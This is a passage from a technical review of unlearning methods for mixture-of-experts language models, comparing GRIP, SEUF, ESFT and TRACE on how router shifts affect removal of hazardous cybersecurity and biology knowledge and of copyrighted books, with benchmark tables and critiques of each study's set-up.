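Fine-tuning a single layer replaced roughly half or more of the selected experts in other layers. MoEEdit, which limits each expert's update so that the expert's output stays the same on a chosen set of texts, replaced about half an expert per token on average.

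The table covers the prompts that the editors used for the new facts. Results on 1,000 unedited examples were almost the same, for example 0.25 instead of 0.24 for fine-tuning in layers 11 to 20, so expert selection shifted about as much on unrelated text as on the edited facts. The shift didn't grow steadily with depth, since for most methods stability was slightly higher in layers 31 to 40 than in layers 11 to 20. At least for edits confined to a few early layers, these figures don't fit well with the usual description of routing shift as a cascade, in which each layer's wrong selection makes the next one worse.

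Training a model for ordinary purposes also shifts its routing. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026), standard fine-tuning considerably altered the base model's routing. The ExpertCondenser method kept the routing almost unchanged and altered the experts' outputs more. It also preserved more of the base model's mathematical ability after training on general instructions without mathematics.

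### What unlearning does to MoE models

Unlearning might be expected to cause larger shifts than ordinary training, since its purpose is to make the model worse at something. *SEUF* began with a pilot study of this, using four unlearning methods:

- **Gradient ascent** trains the model to make more errors on the forget set.
- **Gradient difference** does the same while training the model normally on the retain set.
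- **Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** makes the forget texts less probable than they were in the original model, with a loss that levels off as they become improbable.
- **Representation misdirection (RMU)** works on the model's internal vectors. It pushes those for forget texts towards a fixed random vector, and keeps those for retain texts close to their original values.

The study applied all four to two MoE models, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and to two dense models, LLaMA3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. For each combination, it kept the best result from a search over training settings. Most of the MoE results showed both weak unlearning and a large loss of general ability. The dense models did better on both.

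The table gives the scores for the MoE models. WMDP here means the cybersecurity questions only, and chance is 25% on both tests.

| Method and weights trained | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP | MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 41.9% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 55.5% |
| Gradient ascent, routers and experts | 29.5% | 33.9% | 24.6% | 31.5% |
| Gradient ascent, routers only | 25.3% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 33.2% |
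| Gradient ascent, experts only | 25.4% | 32.4% | 26.0% | 34.4% |
| Gradient difference | 29.6% | 29.7% | 29.0% | 39.3% |
| NPO | 34.5% | 46.1% | 32.0% | 47.0% |
| RMU | 26.1% | 35.6% | 25.3% | 45.4% |

Gradient ascent lowered MMLU scores by more than 20 points on both models, whichever weights the researchers trained. NPO did the least damage but also removed the least knowledge. With RMU's original settings for MoE models, neither model unlearned anything, so the researchers adapted the settings.

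Standard methods did badly on the two MoE models in the pilot study, but the comparison with dense models doesn't prove that routing was the reason. The four models differ in size and training data as well as architecture, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. Gradient ascent also has no retain term, so it can ruin any model if it runs long enough.

For more direct evidence, the researchers ran the forget set through DeepSeek-V2-Lite at several stages of gradient ascent and compared the selected experts with those the original model selected. The overlap fell steadily as training continued, while measured forgetting improved. *SEUF* reports that the selection also changed when the router weights stayed fixed, as R·δu predicts.

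### Why a low forget score may not mean that knowledge is gone

The gate weights give training a way to bypass an expert. When the softmax covers only the selected experts, raising the score of expert n by a small amount changes the routed output y in proportion to

g_n · (E_n(u) − y)

where E_n(u) is the expert's own output. Suppose an expert holds the answer to a hazardous question, so that its output moves the model towards the right answer more than the average of the selected experts does. Lowering its score then makes the right answer less likely, which is exactly what gradient ascent rewards. Training can lower the score by changing the router row or, through earlier layers, by changing u. Once the score falls below the cutoff, the router selects another expert.

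From then on, the original expert's weights receive no direct training signal from that token. Jin and colleagues derive this from the layer formula. An expert that doesn't run has no effect on the layer's output, so the gradient for its weights is zero. The forget set now trains the replacement expert, which may never have held the hazardous knowledge and may do useful work on other text. *SEUF* attributes the loss of general ability to this, and calls the result "fake unlearning".

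A WMDP score near 25% can therefore have at least three explanations. Training may have erased the knowledge from the experts, the knowledge may remain in experts that the router no longer selects for WMDP questions, or the model may be too damaged to answer much at all. Several runs in the table above look like the third case, because their MMLU scores are close to chance.

The run that trained only the routers is the clearest example of knowledge surviving unlearning, since it left the experts unchanged. The evidence from the other runs is indirect, because large weight changes could have shifted the routing as a side effect, and the shift may not be the main reason for the low score.

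The model's answers alone can't settle the question either. Jin and colleagues construct a case in which two experts have the same gate weight and give the same output for the current input. Swapping one for the other leaves every output probability unchanged but changes which weights receive the training signal. To find out which experts an unlearning run has changed, an editor has to record the routing itself.

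### How GRIP constrains the router during training

*GRIP* proposes a way to stop unlearning from changing how the model routes text it should still handle normally. The method restricts only router updates and does not change the unlearning objective, so an editor can combine it with unlearning methods such as gradient difference, NPO or RMU.

The simplest constraint would be to keep every expert's score unchanged on the retain set. If u_i is the router's input for retain token i, and Δr_j is the update to the router row of expert j, the constraint is Δr_j · u_i = 0 for every expert and every retain token. This guarantees the same selection as long as the inputs stay the same, but it is stricter than necessary. If an expert ranks 50th for a token, lowering its score doesn't change which eight experts run.

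GRIP therefore treats selected and unselected experts differently:

- If the router selects expert j for token i, the score must not change: Δr_j · u_i = 0.
- If the router doesn't select expert j, the score may fall by any amount, but it may rise only by less than the margin: Δr_j · u_i ≤ τ_ij − ε.

The margin τ_ij is the lowest selected score minus the score of expert j, and ε is a small safety gap. In the worked example, the first two experts must keep their scores of 2 and 1. The third expert has a margin of 0.1, so its score can rise from 0.9 to just under 1. The fourth has a margin of 2. If the selected scores stay the same and every unselected score stays below them, the selection can't change. In a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gate weights can't change either.

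At each training step, the unlearning method proposes an update to each router row, and GRIP then applies the equality constraints by null-space projection. For each expert, it finds the directions occupied by the retain inputs for which the router selects that expert, and removes the part of the update that lies in those directions. *GRIP* puts the typical number of occupied directions at about 50 out of 2,048, so each row can still change in most directions.

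GRIP handles the margins in a second stage. It samples retain inputs at random, favoring longer vectors, and checks whether the update would raise the unselected expert's score too far. If the increase exceeds the limit by v, GRIP subtracts (v/|u_i|²)·u_i from the update, which lowers that token's score change by exactly v. Correcting one token can change another's score, so GRIP repeats this for up to about 100 samples. The final update should come close to meeting the constraints, though the correction may not be the smallest possible.

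Few sets of vectors have completely unused directions, so an editor must choose a threshold below which a direction counts as free. *GRIP* found that the strictest threshold it tried left WMDP accuracy at 31%, compared with 24% at its preferred setting. The loosest reduced routing stability from 0.96 to 0.89 and MMLU accuracy from 65% to 59%.

Because the constraints apply only to the retain set, the router can still learn to send forget-set tokens to different experts, to the extent that those tokens' vectors point in directions the retain set doesn't use. This freedom may be greatest for the experts that matter most to unlearning, since Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, observe that forget data often relies heavily on a few experts that retain data uses much less. *GRIP* tested adding the same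 constraints for the forget set. WMDP accuracy stayed at 31% and MMLU was about the same at 64%, but training took 2.1 times as long as without constraints. Constraining only the forget set preserved little general ability (41% on MMLU).

### Correcting the router after training

The constraints at each step cover ΔR·u but not R·δu. As training changes the experts in early layers, the inputs of later routers drift, and the directions that GRIP computed from the old inputs go out of date. Recomputing them in full at every step would take a lot of compute.

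The second version of GRIP lets unlearning run without constraints and then recalculates each router once. Let U be a matrix whose columns are the retain inputs in the original model, and let Ũ hold the inputs for the same text after unlearning. The aim is a router R′ that gives the new inputs the scores that the original router R gave the old ones, so that R′·Ũ ≈ R·U. The least-squares solution is

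R′ = R·U·Ũᵀ · (Ũ·Ũᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a tiny number, 10⁻⁶, that keeps the calculation stable. The router that came out of unlearning doesn't appear in the formula. The correction discards whatever training did to that router and computes a new one from the original scores.

GRIP requires the original and corrected scores in each layer to have a cosine similarity above 0.95. Layers that fail this check should use the constraints during training instead. *GRIP* predicts that the correction will have trouble mainly after very aggressive unlearning, in deep layers, and where the forget and retain sets overlap closely.

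The stability figures for this version should be treated with caution. *GRIP*'s memory estimate assumes 2,048 retain vectors per layer, and each router row also has 2,048 weights. A row with that many free weights can match almost any set of 2,048 scores, so we would expect near-perfect stability on the vectors used for the calculation even if routing on other text were poor. An editor should measure routing stability on separate text, and general ability is a better guide to whether the correction has worked.

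### What GRIP preserved

The main experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored about 70% on MMLU before unlearning. The researchers trained each version until its WMDP score was close to that of the unconstrained run, so that no method could look better simply by removing less. These are the results with RMU:

| Treatment of the routers | WMDP (cybersecurity) | MMLU | Routing stability | Training time |
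|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 26% | 35% | 0.43 | 1.00× |
| Frozen router weights | 26% | 32% | 0.57 | 1.00× |
| No score may change on the retain set | 38% | 68% | 0.96 | 1.67× |
| GRIP, during training | 24% | 65% | 0.96 | 1.71× |
| GRIP, after training | 28% | 66% | 0.99 | 1.21× |

Routing stability is an average over the retain set, so it measures routing on ordinary text. A value of 0.43 means that unconstrained unlearning replaced roughly three of the eight experts per token on text where the model's behavior was supposed to stay the same. Both versions of GRIP prevented nearly all of these replacements and preserved most of the model's general ability. The strictest constraint preserved slightly more of that ability but left a WMDP score of 38%, well above chance.

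GRIP also helped with the other unlearning methods. One of these, KL minimisation, combines gradient ascent with a penalty for predictions on the retain set that differ from the original model's.

| Unlearning method | Stability without GRIP | MMLU without GRIP | MMLU, GRIP during training | MMLU, GRIP after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.21 | 32% | 51% | 55% |
| KL minimisation | 0.42 | 35% | 58% | 59% |
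| NPO | 0.45 | 48% | 62% | 59% |
| RMU | 0.43 | 35% | 65% | 66% |

The forget scores match less closely for NPO, where the unconstrained run couldn't get below 33% on WMDP. Both GRIP versions went lower, so this comparison probably understates their advantage.

The measured damage to the unconstrained models depends on whether the test prompts include worked examples. The MMLU scores above come from prompts that do. Without examples, the unconstrained models kept about 66% of the original MMLU score, and the GRIP models kept 86 to 90%. The gap is still large, but smaller than you would expect from the fall from 70% to 35%.

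On the news part of MUSE, GRIP raised the retained-knowledge score from 12.6–21.3 to 39.2–42.7 when used with KL minimisation, NPO or RMU. A dense model, LLaMA-2-7B, reached 44.6 in the original benchmark study. With gradient difference, the better GRIP run scored only 11.4. Stable routing therefore doesn't make up for an unlearning objective that does too much damage in other ways.

*GRIP* also repeated the RMU experiment on Qwen1.5-MoE. MMLU was 38% without constraints, 61% with constraints during training and 63% with the correction afterwards. The last two scores are higher than the 59.8% that *SEUF* reports for the same model before unlearning, but this doesn't show that unlearning improved the model, because *SEUF* used prompts without examples.

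GRIP puts a hard constraint on routing changes, where SEUF only penalizes them, and it trains every expert that runs, where SEUF trains only the one most involved with the forget set. *GRIP* tested all four combinations of these choices with RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The hard constraint raised stability from 0.88–0.89 to 0.96, regardless of how many experts were trained. Training all the experts instead of one reduced MMLU from 58% to 47% under the soft penalty, but increased it from 60% to 65% under the hard constraint. Training more experts seems to help only when routing stays stable.

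### Why freezing the router isn't enough

Freezing the router weights, which seems like the simplest way to keep the selection stable, raised stability only from 0.43 to 0.57 with RMU. MMLU was 32%, slightly lower than with no constraint. Freezing takes no extra time, and unlearning can then change only the experts.

Freezing the router sets ΔR to zero in the formula for the scores, but R·δu remains, so the scores can still change. Unlearning changes the experts in one layer, and their new outputs change the residual stream, so the frozen routers in later layers apply their old weights to new inputs. *SEUF* found the same with a different unlearning method and a different model. The results of Gu and colleagues show how large the effect can be after editing only one layer.

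Freezing the router can even rule out one way to repair expert selection. When the router's inputs drift, its weights have to change to keep its scores the same, and the correction after training makes that change.

GRIP's constraints during training give similar results to the correction after training, but it is less clear why the constraints do so much better than freezing the router. A frozen router has an update of zero, which satisfies every equality and margin constraint, so the constraints alone can't explain why stability is 0.96 with GRIP and 0.57 with freezing. One possible explanation is that GRIP's router can still learn in the free directions. If the drift δu lies partly in those directions, training on the retain set could teach the router to cancel some of R·δu. Measuring how much of the drift the router cancels in each layer would test this.

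Another option is to record the original selection and force the model to use it during training. Researchers already do this in reinforcement learning, where one program generates the responses and another trains on them. Jin and colleagues object that this biases training, because experts that the current router would select receive no training signal. In unlearning, that could be an advantage, since the editor wants to train the experts that originally processed the forget set. However, the finished model runs without the forcing, so its router and the inputs to it would still have to produce the original selection.

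### Restoring the original selection as a diagnostic

If unlearning has only bypassed the knowledge, some of it should reappear when the edited model runs with the original model's expert selection. *GRIP* tested this on the WMDP questions where unlearning had changed the selection.

| Method | WMDP, edited model's own selection | WMDP, original selection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU without constraints | 26% | 37% | 11 points |
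| SEUF | 25% | 33% | 8 points |
| GRIP, during training | 24% | 27% | 3 points |

*GRIP* reports recovery of 11%, 8% and 3%. These figures are differences in accuracy points, as its appendix defines them, although the paper also describes them as the fraction of forgotten questions that the model can answer again. Converting 11 points into a share of the lost knowledge requires dividing by the number of points that unlearning removed. An earlier version of the paper gave 61% for the unconstrained baseline, so readers may see both numbers.

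The result supports the idea that ordinary unlearning leaves some knowledge in bypassed experts. However, the scores in the first column match those for the whole test, while the second column covers only questions with changed routing, so part of the difference could come from the choice of questions. Low recovery also doesn't prove erasure, because the original experts receive inputs that have drifted and might contain knowledge that those inputs don't elicit.

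Bypassed experts may not account for all of the recoverable knowledge. When the researchers kept the edited routers and changed only how they presented the questions, WMDP scores rose by an average of 11.5 points for the unconstrained model, 8.5 for SEUF and 4.5 for GRIP, compared with 2.5 for a dense model. Restoring the original selection of experts produced about the same gains. Either the new wording led the routers back to the original experts, or some of the knowledge had never depended on that selection. Recording the routing on the reworded questions would show which explanation is correct.

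The recovery tests covered only the version of GRIP that applies constraints during training. They are more important for the version that applies a correction after training, because it lets unlearning reroute tokens freely and then restores the routing of ordinary text. This could make any knowledge left in bypassed experts easier to reach. That version's WMDP score of 28% suggests that this wasn't a large problem with RMU, but a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of erasure for the reasons given above.

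### Costs and limits

Unlearning takes 1.71 times as long with constraints during training, and 1.21 times as long with the correction afterwards. Storing a full projection matrix for every expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would need about 52 gigabytes at two bytes per number. GRIP stores only the directions that the retain set uses, which takes about one-fortieth of the space, and keeps most of them outside GPU memory. The correction needs about 0.8 gigabytes for the retain inputs before and after unlearning, plus 25 megabytes for a copy of the original routers. *GRIP* acknowledges that storing the inputs could be a burden for much deeper models.

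A more basic limit is that GRIP preserves the routing of a model that saw the forget set. Unlearning tries to imitate a model trained from scratch without that data, and such a model might use its experts differently, even on ordinary text. *GRIP* considers preserving the original routing acceptable when the forget set had little influence on the routers, but warns that this aim could diverge from imitating the retrained model when the forget set is large or closely related to the retain set. Biology is a likely case because hazardous and ordinary questions share much of their vocabulary, but the WMDP results here cover only cybersecurity. Preserving the original routing also preserves any biases in it.

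GRIP does not formally guarantee that routing will stay the same over a whole training run. Its mathematical result covers the margin corrections within a single step, with the inputs held fixed, and the evidence beyond that is experimental. Some of the supporting experiments used only one run per setting, and *GRIP* advises against reading much into differences below about 0.02 in its layer-by-layer tests. The 30-point gain in MMLU with RMU is far larger than that, but the small differences between the two versions of GRIP aren't a strong reason to choose one over the other.

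## Choosing which experts to change when removing knowledge

GRIP lets unlearning change every expert but restricts the router. Other methods restrict which experts unlearning can change. They rely on text about a narrow topic going mostly to a few experts in each layer.

*SEUF* measured how tokens are distributed among experts by running WMDP's forget texts through DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 routed experts per layer and selects 6 for each token. If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert would receive 9.4% of them, but about 6 to 9 experts per layer handled most of the tokens. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, found a similar pattern while studying how to fine-tune the same model for tasks such as mathematics, translation and predicting legal judgments. Two separate samples from one task shared nearly all of their six most-used experts in each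 layer, while samples from different tasks shared almost none.

An expert that runs often on a topic doesn't necessarily store knowledge about it. It might handle Latin names or citation formats, which also appear in harmless biology texts. How often an expert runs is therefore only a rough guide to where the knowledge is stored.

### Three rules for choosing experts

SEUF changes one expert in the whole model. It runs a sample of the forget set through the original model and averages each expert's gate weight over all tokens, counting zero when the router doesn't select the expert. It then trains only the expert with the highest average, along with its router. A sample of 100,000 tokens is enough for a stable ranking, since its top six experts in each layer overlapped by 94% with those from the full forget set. The average doesn't account for the size of each expert's output, but including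 it left the ranking almost unchanged.

SEUF also adds an anchor loss to keep the router selecting this expert. The loss is the squared distance between the router's gate weights and a list with 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for all others. If the chosen expert has a gate weight of 0.2 and five others have 0.1 each, the loss is 0.8² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.69. It reaches zero only when the chosen expert has all the weight, so it pushes the router to give that expert more weight than it originally did.

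The anchor loss made little difference in SEUF's own test. Without it, MMLU after unlearning was 54.4%, compared with 54.9% at the best setting, and forgetting was equally complete. Freezing the router would be a simpler way to keep the expert selected. Editing a single expert leaves all the weights before its router unchanged, so the router receives the same inputs for a given text. If the router were also frozen, it would select exactly the same experts in that layer, though routing in later layers could still shift.

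**ESFT** (expert-specialised fine-tuning) chooses experts in every layer. Wang and colleagues developed it to teach models new tasks, and later studies adapted it to unlearning. It ranks the experts in each layer by average gate weight, or by the share of selections that go to each expert, and takes the top experts until their scores add up to a threshold p. If the leading experts in a layer score 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03 and p is 0.1, ESFT trains the first two. It freezes everything else, including the routers.

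In the original fine-tuning experiments, ESFT trained 2 to 15 experts per layer on average, depending on the task. Replacing the selected experts with random ones lowered average task performance by 2.8 or 4.4 points, depending on the selection score. For unlearning, *SEUF* used a threshold of 0.15, which selected about 3% of the model's weights. Each expert contains about 0.06% of the weights, so this was around 50 experts, or roughly two per layer.

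**TRACE** (Targeted Routing-Aware Calibration of Experts), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, selects experts that run unusually often on the forget set. It computes the share of forget tokens that reach each expert, pools the shares from all layers, and applies a standard rule for outliers:

threshold = Q3 + 1.5 · (Q3 − Q1)

A quarter of the experts have shares below Q1, and a quarter have shares above Q3. If Q1 is 0.02 and Q3 is 0.12, the threshold is 0.27, so TRACE trains every expert that runs on at least 27% of forget tokens. The number of experts it trains depends on how concentrated the routing is, and some layers may have none.

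| Method | Score | Experts chosen | Routers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEUF | Average gate weight | One in the whole model | Trains one, with the anchor loss |
| ESFT | Average gate weight or share of selections | The top few in every layer | Frozen |
| TRACE | Share of tokens | All outliers across the model | Frozen |

TRACE and SEUF can rank the same experts differently. For example, one expert might run on half the forget tokens with a gate weight of 0.05, while another runs on a fifth of them with a gate weight of 0.4. Averaged over all the forget tokens, their gate weights are 0.025 and 0.08. TRACE would rank the first expert higher, and SEUF the second.

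All three rules choose experts using only the forget set, so they can pick experts that are used heavily on every kind of text. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* by subtracting an expert's share of general tokens from its share of hazardous ones. An expert with shares of 0.50 on hazardous text and 0.45 on general text then scores 0.05, while one with shares of 0.30 and 0.02 scores 0.28. Their method, REX, copies the chosen experts, trains the copies to hold the hazardous knowledge, and deletes the copies before release.

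### Why the retain set protects some experts less than others

Choosing the right experts doesn't guarantee that the retain set will protect them. Xie and colleagues explain why using gradient difference, in which a coefficient λ controls how much the retain loss counts.

Each loss is an average over all the tokens in its set, but only tokens that reach an expert contribute to that expert's gradient. Suppose the forget set has N tokens and m of them reach the expert. The expert's forget gradient is the sum over those m tokens divided by N. This equals their average gradient multiplied by m/N, the share of forget tokens that reach the expert. The same holds for the retain set, so the expert's total gradient is

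−p_f · G_f + λ · p_r · G_r

where p_f and p_r are the shares of forget and retain tokens that reach the expert, and G_f and G_r are the average gradients over those tokens.

Suppose an expert runs on half the forget tokens and a twentieth of the retain tokens, so p_f is 0.5 and p_r is 0.05. If λ is 1 and the two average gradients are the same size, the forget set pulls on this expert ten times as hard as the retain set. Setting λ to 10 would balance the two, but λ applies to every expert:

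| Expert | p_f | p_r | Forget pull : retain pull, λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 : 10 | 1 : 100 |

The λ that balances an expert is p_f/p_r, which is 10 for A, 1 for B and 0.1 for C, so no single value balances all three. A λ high enough to protect A would largely stop unlearning in B, even though B processes as much of the forget set as A does.

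Xie and colleagues found this imbalance in DeepSeek and Qwen models when they compared WMDP's forget texts with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles often used as a retain set.

AdamW, the optimiser used in all of these experiments, doesn't remove the imbalance either. It scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, which offsets much of the difference between busy and idle experts but doesn't change the ratio of forget to retain gradient within each expert.

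The imbalance between forget and retain gradients in an expert depends on token shares and on the sizes of the average gradients, which can also differ. For example, the gradient on an expert's down-projection is proportional to its gate weight. If an expert has a gate weight of 0.4 on forget tokens and 0.1 on retain tokens, the imbalance is about four times as large as it would be from token shares alone. Early in training, the retain gradient also tends to be small because the model already predicts ordinary text well.

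### Reweighting the retain tokens

TRACE corrects the imbalance by giving more weight to retain tokens that reach the chosen experts. Suppose expert A is the only chosen expert, and 50 of the 1,000 retain tokens in a batch reach it. If each of these 50 tokens counts ten times, their weighted share is 50 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.5, which matches the share of forget tokens that reach the expert. The other 950 retain tokens keep a weight of 1.

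With many chosen experts, one token can reach several of them, so TRACE finds all the weights together by minimising

|Mᵀα / N − p_f|² + γ · |α − 1|²

Here N is the number of retain tokens, and α lists their weights, each of which must be at least 1. M has a row for each retain token and a column for each chosen expert, with 1 where the token reaches the expert and 0 elsewhere. The list p_f contains the chosen experts' forget shares. The first term brings the weighted retain shares close to the forget shares, and the second keeps the weights from growing too large. TRACE repeats this calculation for every batch, which adds about 5% to training time. It can't protect an expert that no retain token in the batch reaches.

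Anyone reproducing the method should check how large the weights become. For a single chosen expert, the formula gives its tokens a weight of (p_f + γN)/(p_r + γN). With 1,000 tokens and γ at 0.1, the lowest value that Xie and colleagues tried, the weight is only 1.004, so the reweighting would have almost no effect. Dividing the second term by the number of tokens would give a weight of 4. The software may include a similar scaling that the formula omits.

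### Results on hazardous knowledge

Xie and colleagues tested the three rules on two models, with WikiText as the retain set. "Selection only" applies gradient difference to the experts that TRACE selects, without reweighting.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: cyber | Biology | MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: cyber | Biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 42.4% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 39.5% | 58.6% | 56.7% |
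| Gradient ascent | 29.6% | 26.5% | 32.2% | 29.3% | 27.0% | 33.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.6% | 24.7% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 32.7% | 37.2% |
| NPO | 26.9% | 24.7% | 24.8% | 22.5% | 25.3% | 24.7% |
| SEUF | 25.5% | 26.7% | 49.2% | 30.5% | 26.0% | 45.5% |
| ESFT | 30.0% | 26.6% | 53.2% | 25.9% | 24.0% | 51.0% |
| Selection only | 28.1% | 25.1% | 57.3% | 25.7% | 24.2% | 53.4% |
| TRACE | 27.5% | 26.6% | 58.2% | 26.5% | 26.2% | 55.4% |

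TRACE lowered MMLU by only 1.3 points on each model while reducing both hazardous-knowledge scores to near chance. ESFT, the next-best published method, lowered MMLU by about 6 points on each.

Most of TRACE's advantage over gradient difference came from choosing which experts to change. On Qwen1.5-MoE, selection alone raised MMLU by 34.4 points, and reweighting added 0.9. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the gains were 16.1 and 2.1 points, but reweighting also raised the average hazardous-knowledge score by 1.4 points, so part of the 2.1-point gain may come from forgetting less. With NPO on Qwen1.5-MoE, selection raised MMLU from 24.8% to 57.7%, and reweighting raised it to 58.4%.

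These results fit only part of the theory. Training fewer experts accounted for most of the reduction in damage, but if weak protection from the retain set were the main cause, reweighting should have helped a lot. Training fewer experts may help because the untouched experts still process ordinary text normally, which limits the damage to any one token.

The methods also had different amounts of training. Gradient difference ran for 100 steps, ESFT for 200 and TRACE for 300, all at the same learning rate. SEUF ran for 100 steps at four times that rate. Plain gradient difference had already reduced MMLU accuracy on Qwen1.5-MoE to about chance, so stopping it earlier might have given a better result.

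Using better retain data is an alternative to reweighting. When Xie and colleagues replaced WikiText with WMDP's retain texts, which cover ordinary biology and cybersecurity, plain gradient difference did about as well as TRACE with WikiText. The routers sent these texts to experts more similar to those that process the forget set. An editor who can collect such texts may not need TRACE, although collecting good ones for a hazardous field takes effort.

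### Results on copyrighted books

Xie and colleagues also used the books part of MUSE to remove the Harry Potter novels from Qwen3-30B-A3B, with articles from a fan wiki as the retain set. The scores measure how much the model's output overlaps with the correct text or answer.

| Method | Verbatim recall of the books | Knowledge of the books | Knowledge of the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 15.9 | 45.8 | 62.5 |
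| Gradient ascent | 7.5 | 10.9 | 13.8 |
| Gradient difference | 6.9 | 36.5 | 57.2 |
| NPO | 5.1 | 34.1 | 62.6 |
| SEUF | 0.3 | 11.4 | 55.5 |
| ESFT | 0.0 | 26.6 | 58.7 |
| Selection only | 0.0 | 7.4 | 55.2 |
| TRACE | 0.0 | 10.7 | 66.0 |

Reweighting made a much bigger difference here, raising the retain score by 10.8 points while knowledge of the books rose by 3.3. TRACE's retain score is higher than the original model's, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the model learning from the wiki during unlearning. The score therefore reflects both preserved and new knowledge. TRACE also trained for two passes over the data, while the baselines trained for one.

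Another weakness of the comparison is that the ordinary methods may not have changed the experts at all. For gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, the researchers trained low-rank adapters on "all linear modules", a setting that can miss the experts in software that combines them into blocks. If that happened here, these runs changed mainly attention, and the table compares edits to different components as well as different ways of choosing experts.

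MUSE's test of whether an outsider can detect the training texts is also hard to interpret here. A score of zero should mean that the model looks as if it had never seen the books, but the original model, which did see them, scores exactly zero. This suggests that Xie and colleagues used the original model as the reference, in which case a score near zero means only that a model resembles the original.

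### SEUF's own results and the reruns

*SEUF* reports a clear improvement over ordinary unlearning in its own experiments. These are its results on Qwen1.5-MoE, where the hazardous-knowledge test covers only cybersecurity:

| Unlearning method | WMDP without SEUF | MMLU without SEUF | WMDP with SEUF | MMLU with SEUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.5% | 33.9% | 29.9% | 50.1% |
| Gradient difference | 29.6% | 29.7% | 24.5% | 53.0% |
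| NPO | 34.5% | 46.1% | 32.0% | 54.7% |
| RMU | 26.1% | 35.6% | 25.4% | 53.5% |

On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SEUF raised MMLU from 31.5% to 51.0% with gradient ascent, but only from 47.0% to 47.9% with NPO.

Other researchers have confirmed that SEUF helps. In *GRIP*'s tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, SEUF raised MMLU from 32% to 44% with gradient difference and from 35% to 58% with RMU. On Qwen1.5-MoE, *GRIP* obtained 53% using SEUF with RMU, almost the same as the SEUF paper's own figure. However, *GRIP* describes SEUF's anchor as a penalty on router weights, while the original penalises gate weights, so *GRIP* may not have reproduced the method exactly.

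Whether SEUF is better than ESFT is less clear. The table gives MMLU first and the cybersecurity score in brackets.

| Model | SEUF, own study | ESFT, same study | SEUF, Xie and colleagues | ESFT, same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 50.1% (29.9%) | 45.1% (31.5%) | 49.2% (25.5%) | 53.2% (30.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 51.0% (27.0%) | 51.1% (27.4%) | 45.5% (30.5%) | 51.0% (25.9%) |

In the *SEUF* paper, SEUF beat ESFT on Qwen1.5-MoE and tied with it on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Xie and colleagues found that ESFT gave higher MMLU scores than SEUF on both models, although it also removed less cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen1.5-MoE. The two studies used different set-ups. *SEUF* used gradient ascent for both methods and a higher threshold for ESFT, and reports a learning rate of 0.0001 for SEUF. Xie and colleagues used 0.0002 for SEUF, which they describe as the original setting. The higher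 rate may have damaged the models more.

### One expert or several

*SEUF* concludes that changing one expert works best. With gradient ascent on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and forgetting held at about the same level, MMLU accuracy was 51.0% after editing one routed expert, 46.5% after editing six in the same layer, and 25.7% after editing six in different layers. Also editing four shared experts along with the single routed expert reduced accuracy to 35.5%, as we would expect, since shared experts process every token.

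*SEUF* attributes the especially poor result from editing experts in different layers to the changes disrupting each other. But on Qwen1.5-MoE, with a forget set about real people from the RWKU benchmark, MMLU was higher after editing six experts in different layers (38.7%) than after editing six in one layer (25.7%). Editing one expert was still best, at 57.1%.

Both tests used gradient ascent, which has no retain term. Nothing opposes the forget gradient in each additional expert, which may explain why editing more experts did more damage. TRACE's selection also edits several experts, but with a retain loss, and it preserved more MMLU accuracy than SEUF did. Even with gradient ascent, ESFT matched SEUF on Mixtral. MMLU fell from 68.9% to 63.9% with ESFT and 63.6% with SEUF, and both removed about the same amount of hazardous knowledge. The evidence therefore supports editing one expert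 when there is no retain loss, but not as a general rule.

The choice of expert also matters. *SEUF* made DeepSeek-V2-Lite forget the people in RWKU by changing one expert at a time, using the top expert from a different layer each time. MMLU accuracy stayed above 54% for experts with average gate weights from 0.21 down to 0.09. It fell to 42.6% for an expert at 0.08 and 23.6% for one at 0.06. A less-used expert probably needs a larger change to have the same effect on the forget set. But the experts were also in different layers, so depth may be part of the reason.

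Editing a single expert may disrupt the model's use of knowledge without erasing it. *SEUF* used RMU to compare editing its chosen expert with editing a random one. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the cybersecurity score was 25.4% after editing the chosen expert and 35.1% after editing the random one. But on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, editing the random expert gave a slightly lower score, 27.2% compared with 28.6%. A random expert is unlikely to have stored most of the model's knowledge of cyberattacks, so a more plausible explanation is that its altered output interfered with how later layers used knowledge stored elsewhere. Editing the chosen expert did cause both models to forget much more about the people in RWKU.

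The results of *GRIP*'s recovery test, which restores the original selection of experts, also support editing several experts. With a hard constraint on the router, recovery was 7 points after training one expert and 3 after training all of them. With SEUF's softer penalty, training all the experts reduced recovery only from 8 points to 7.

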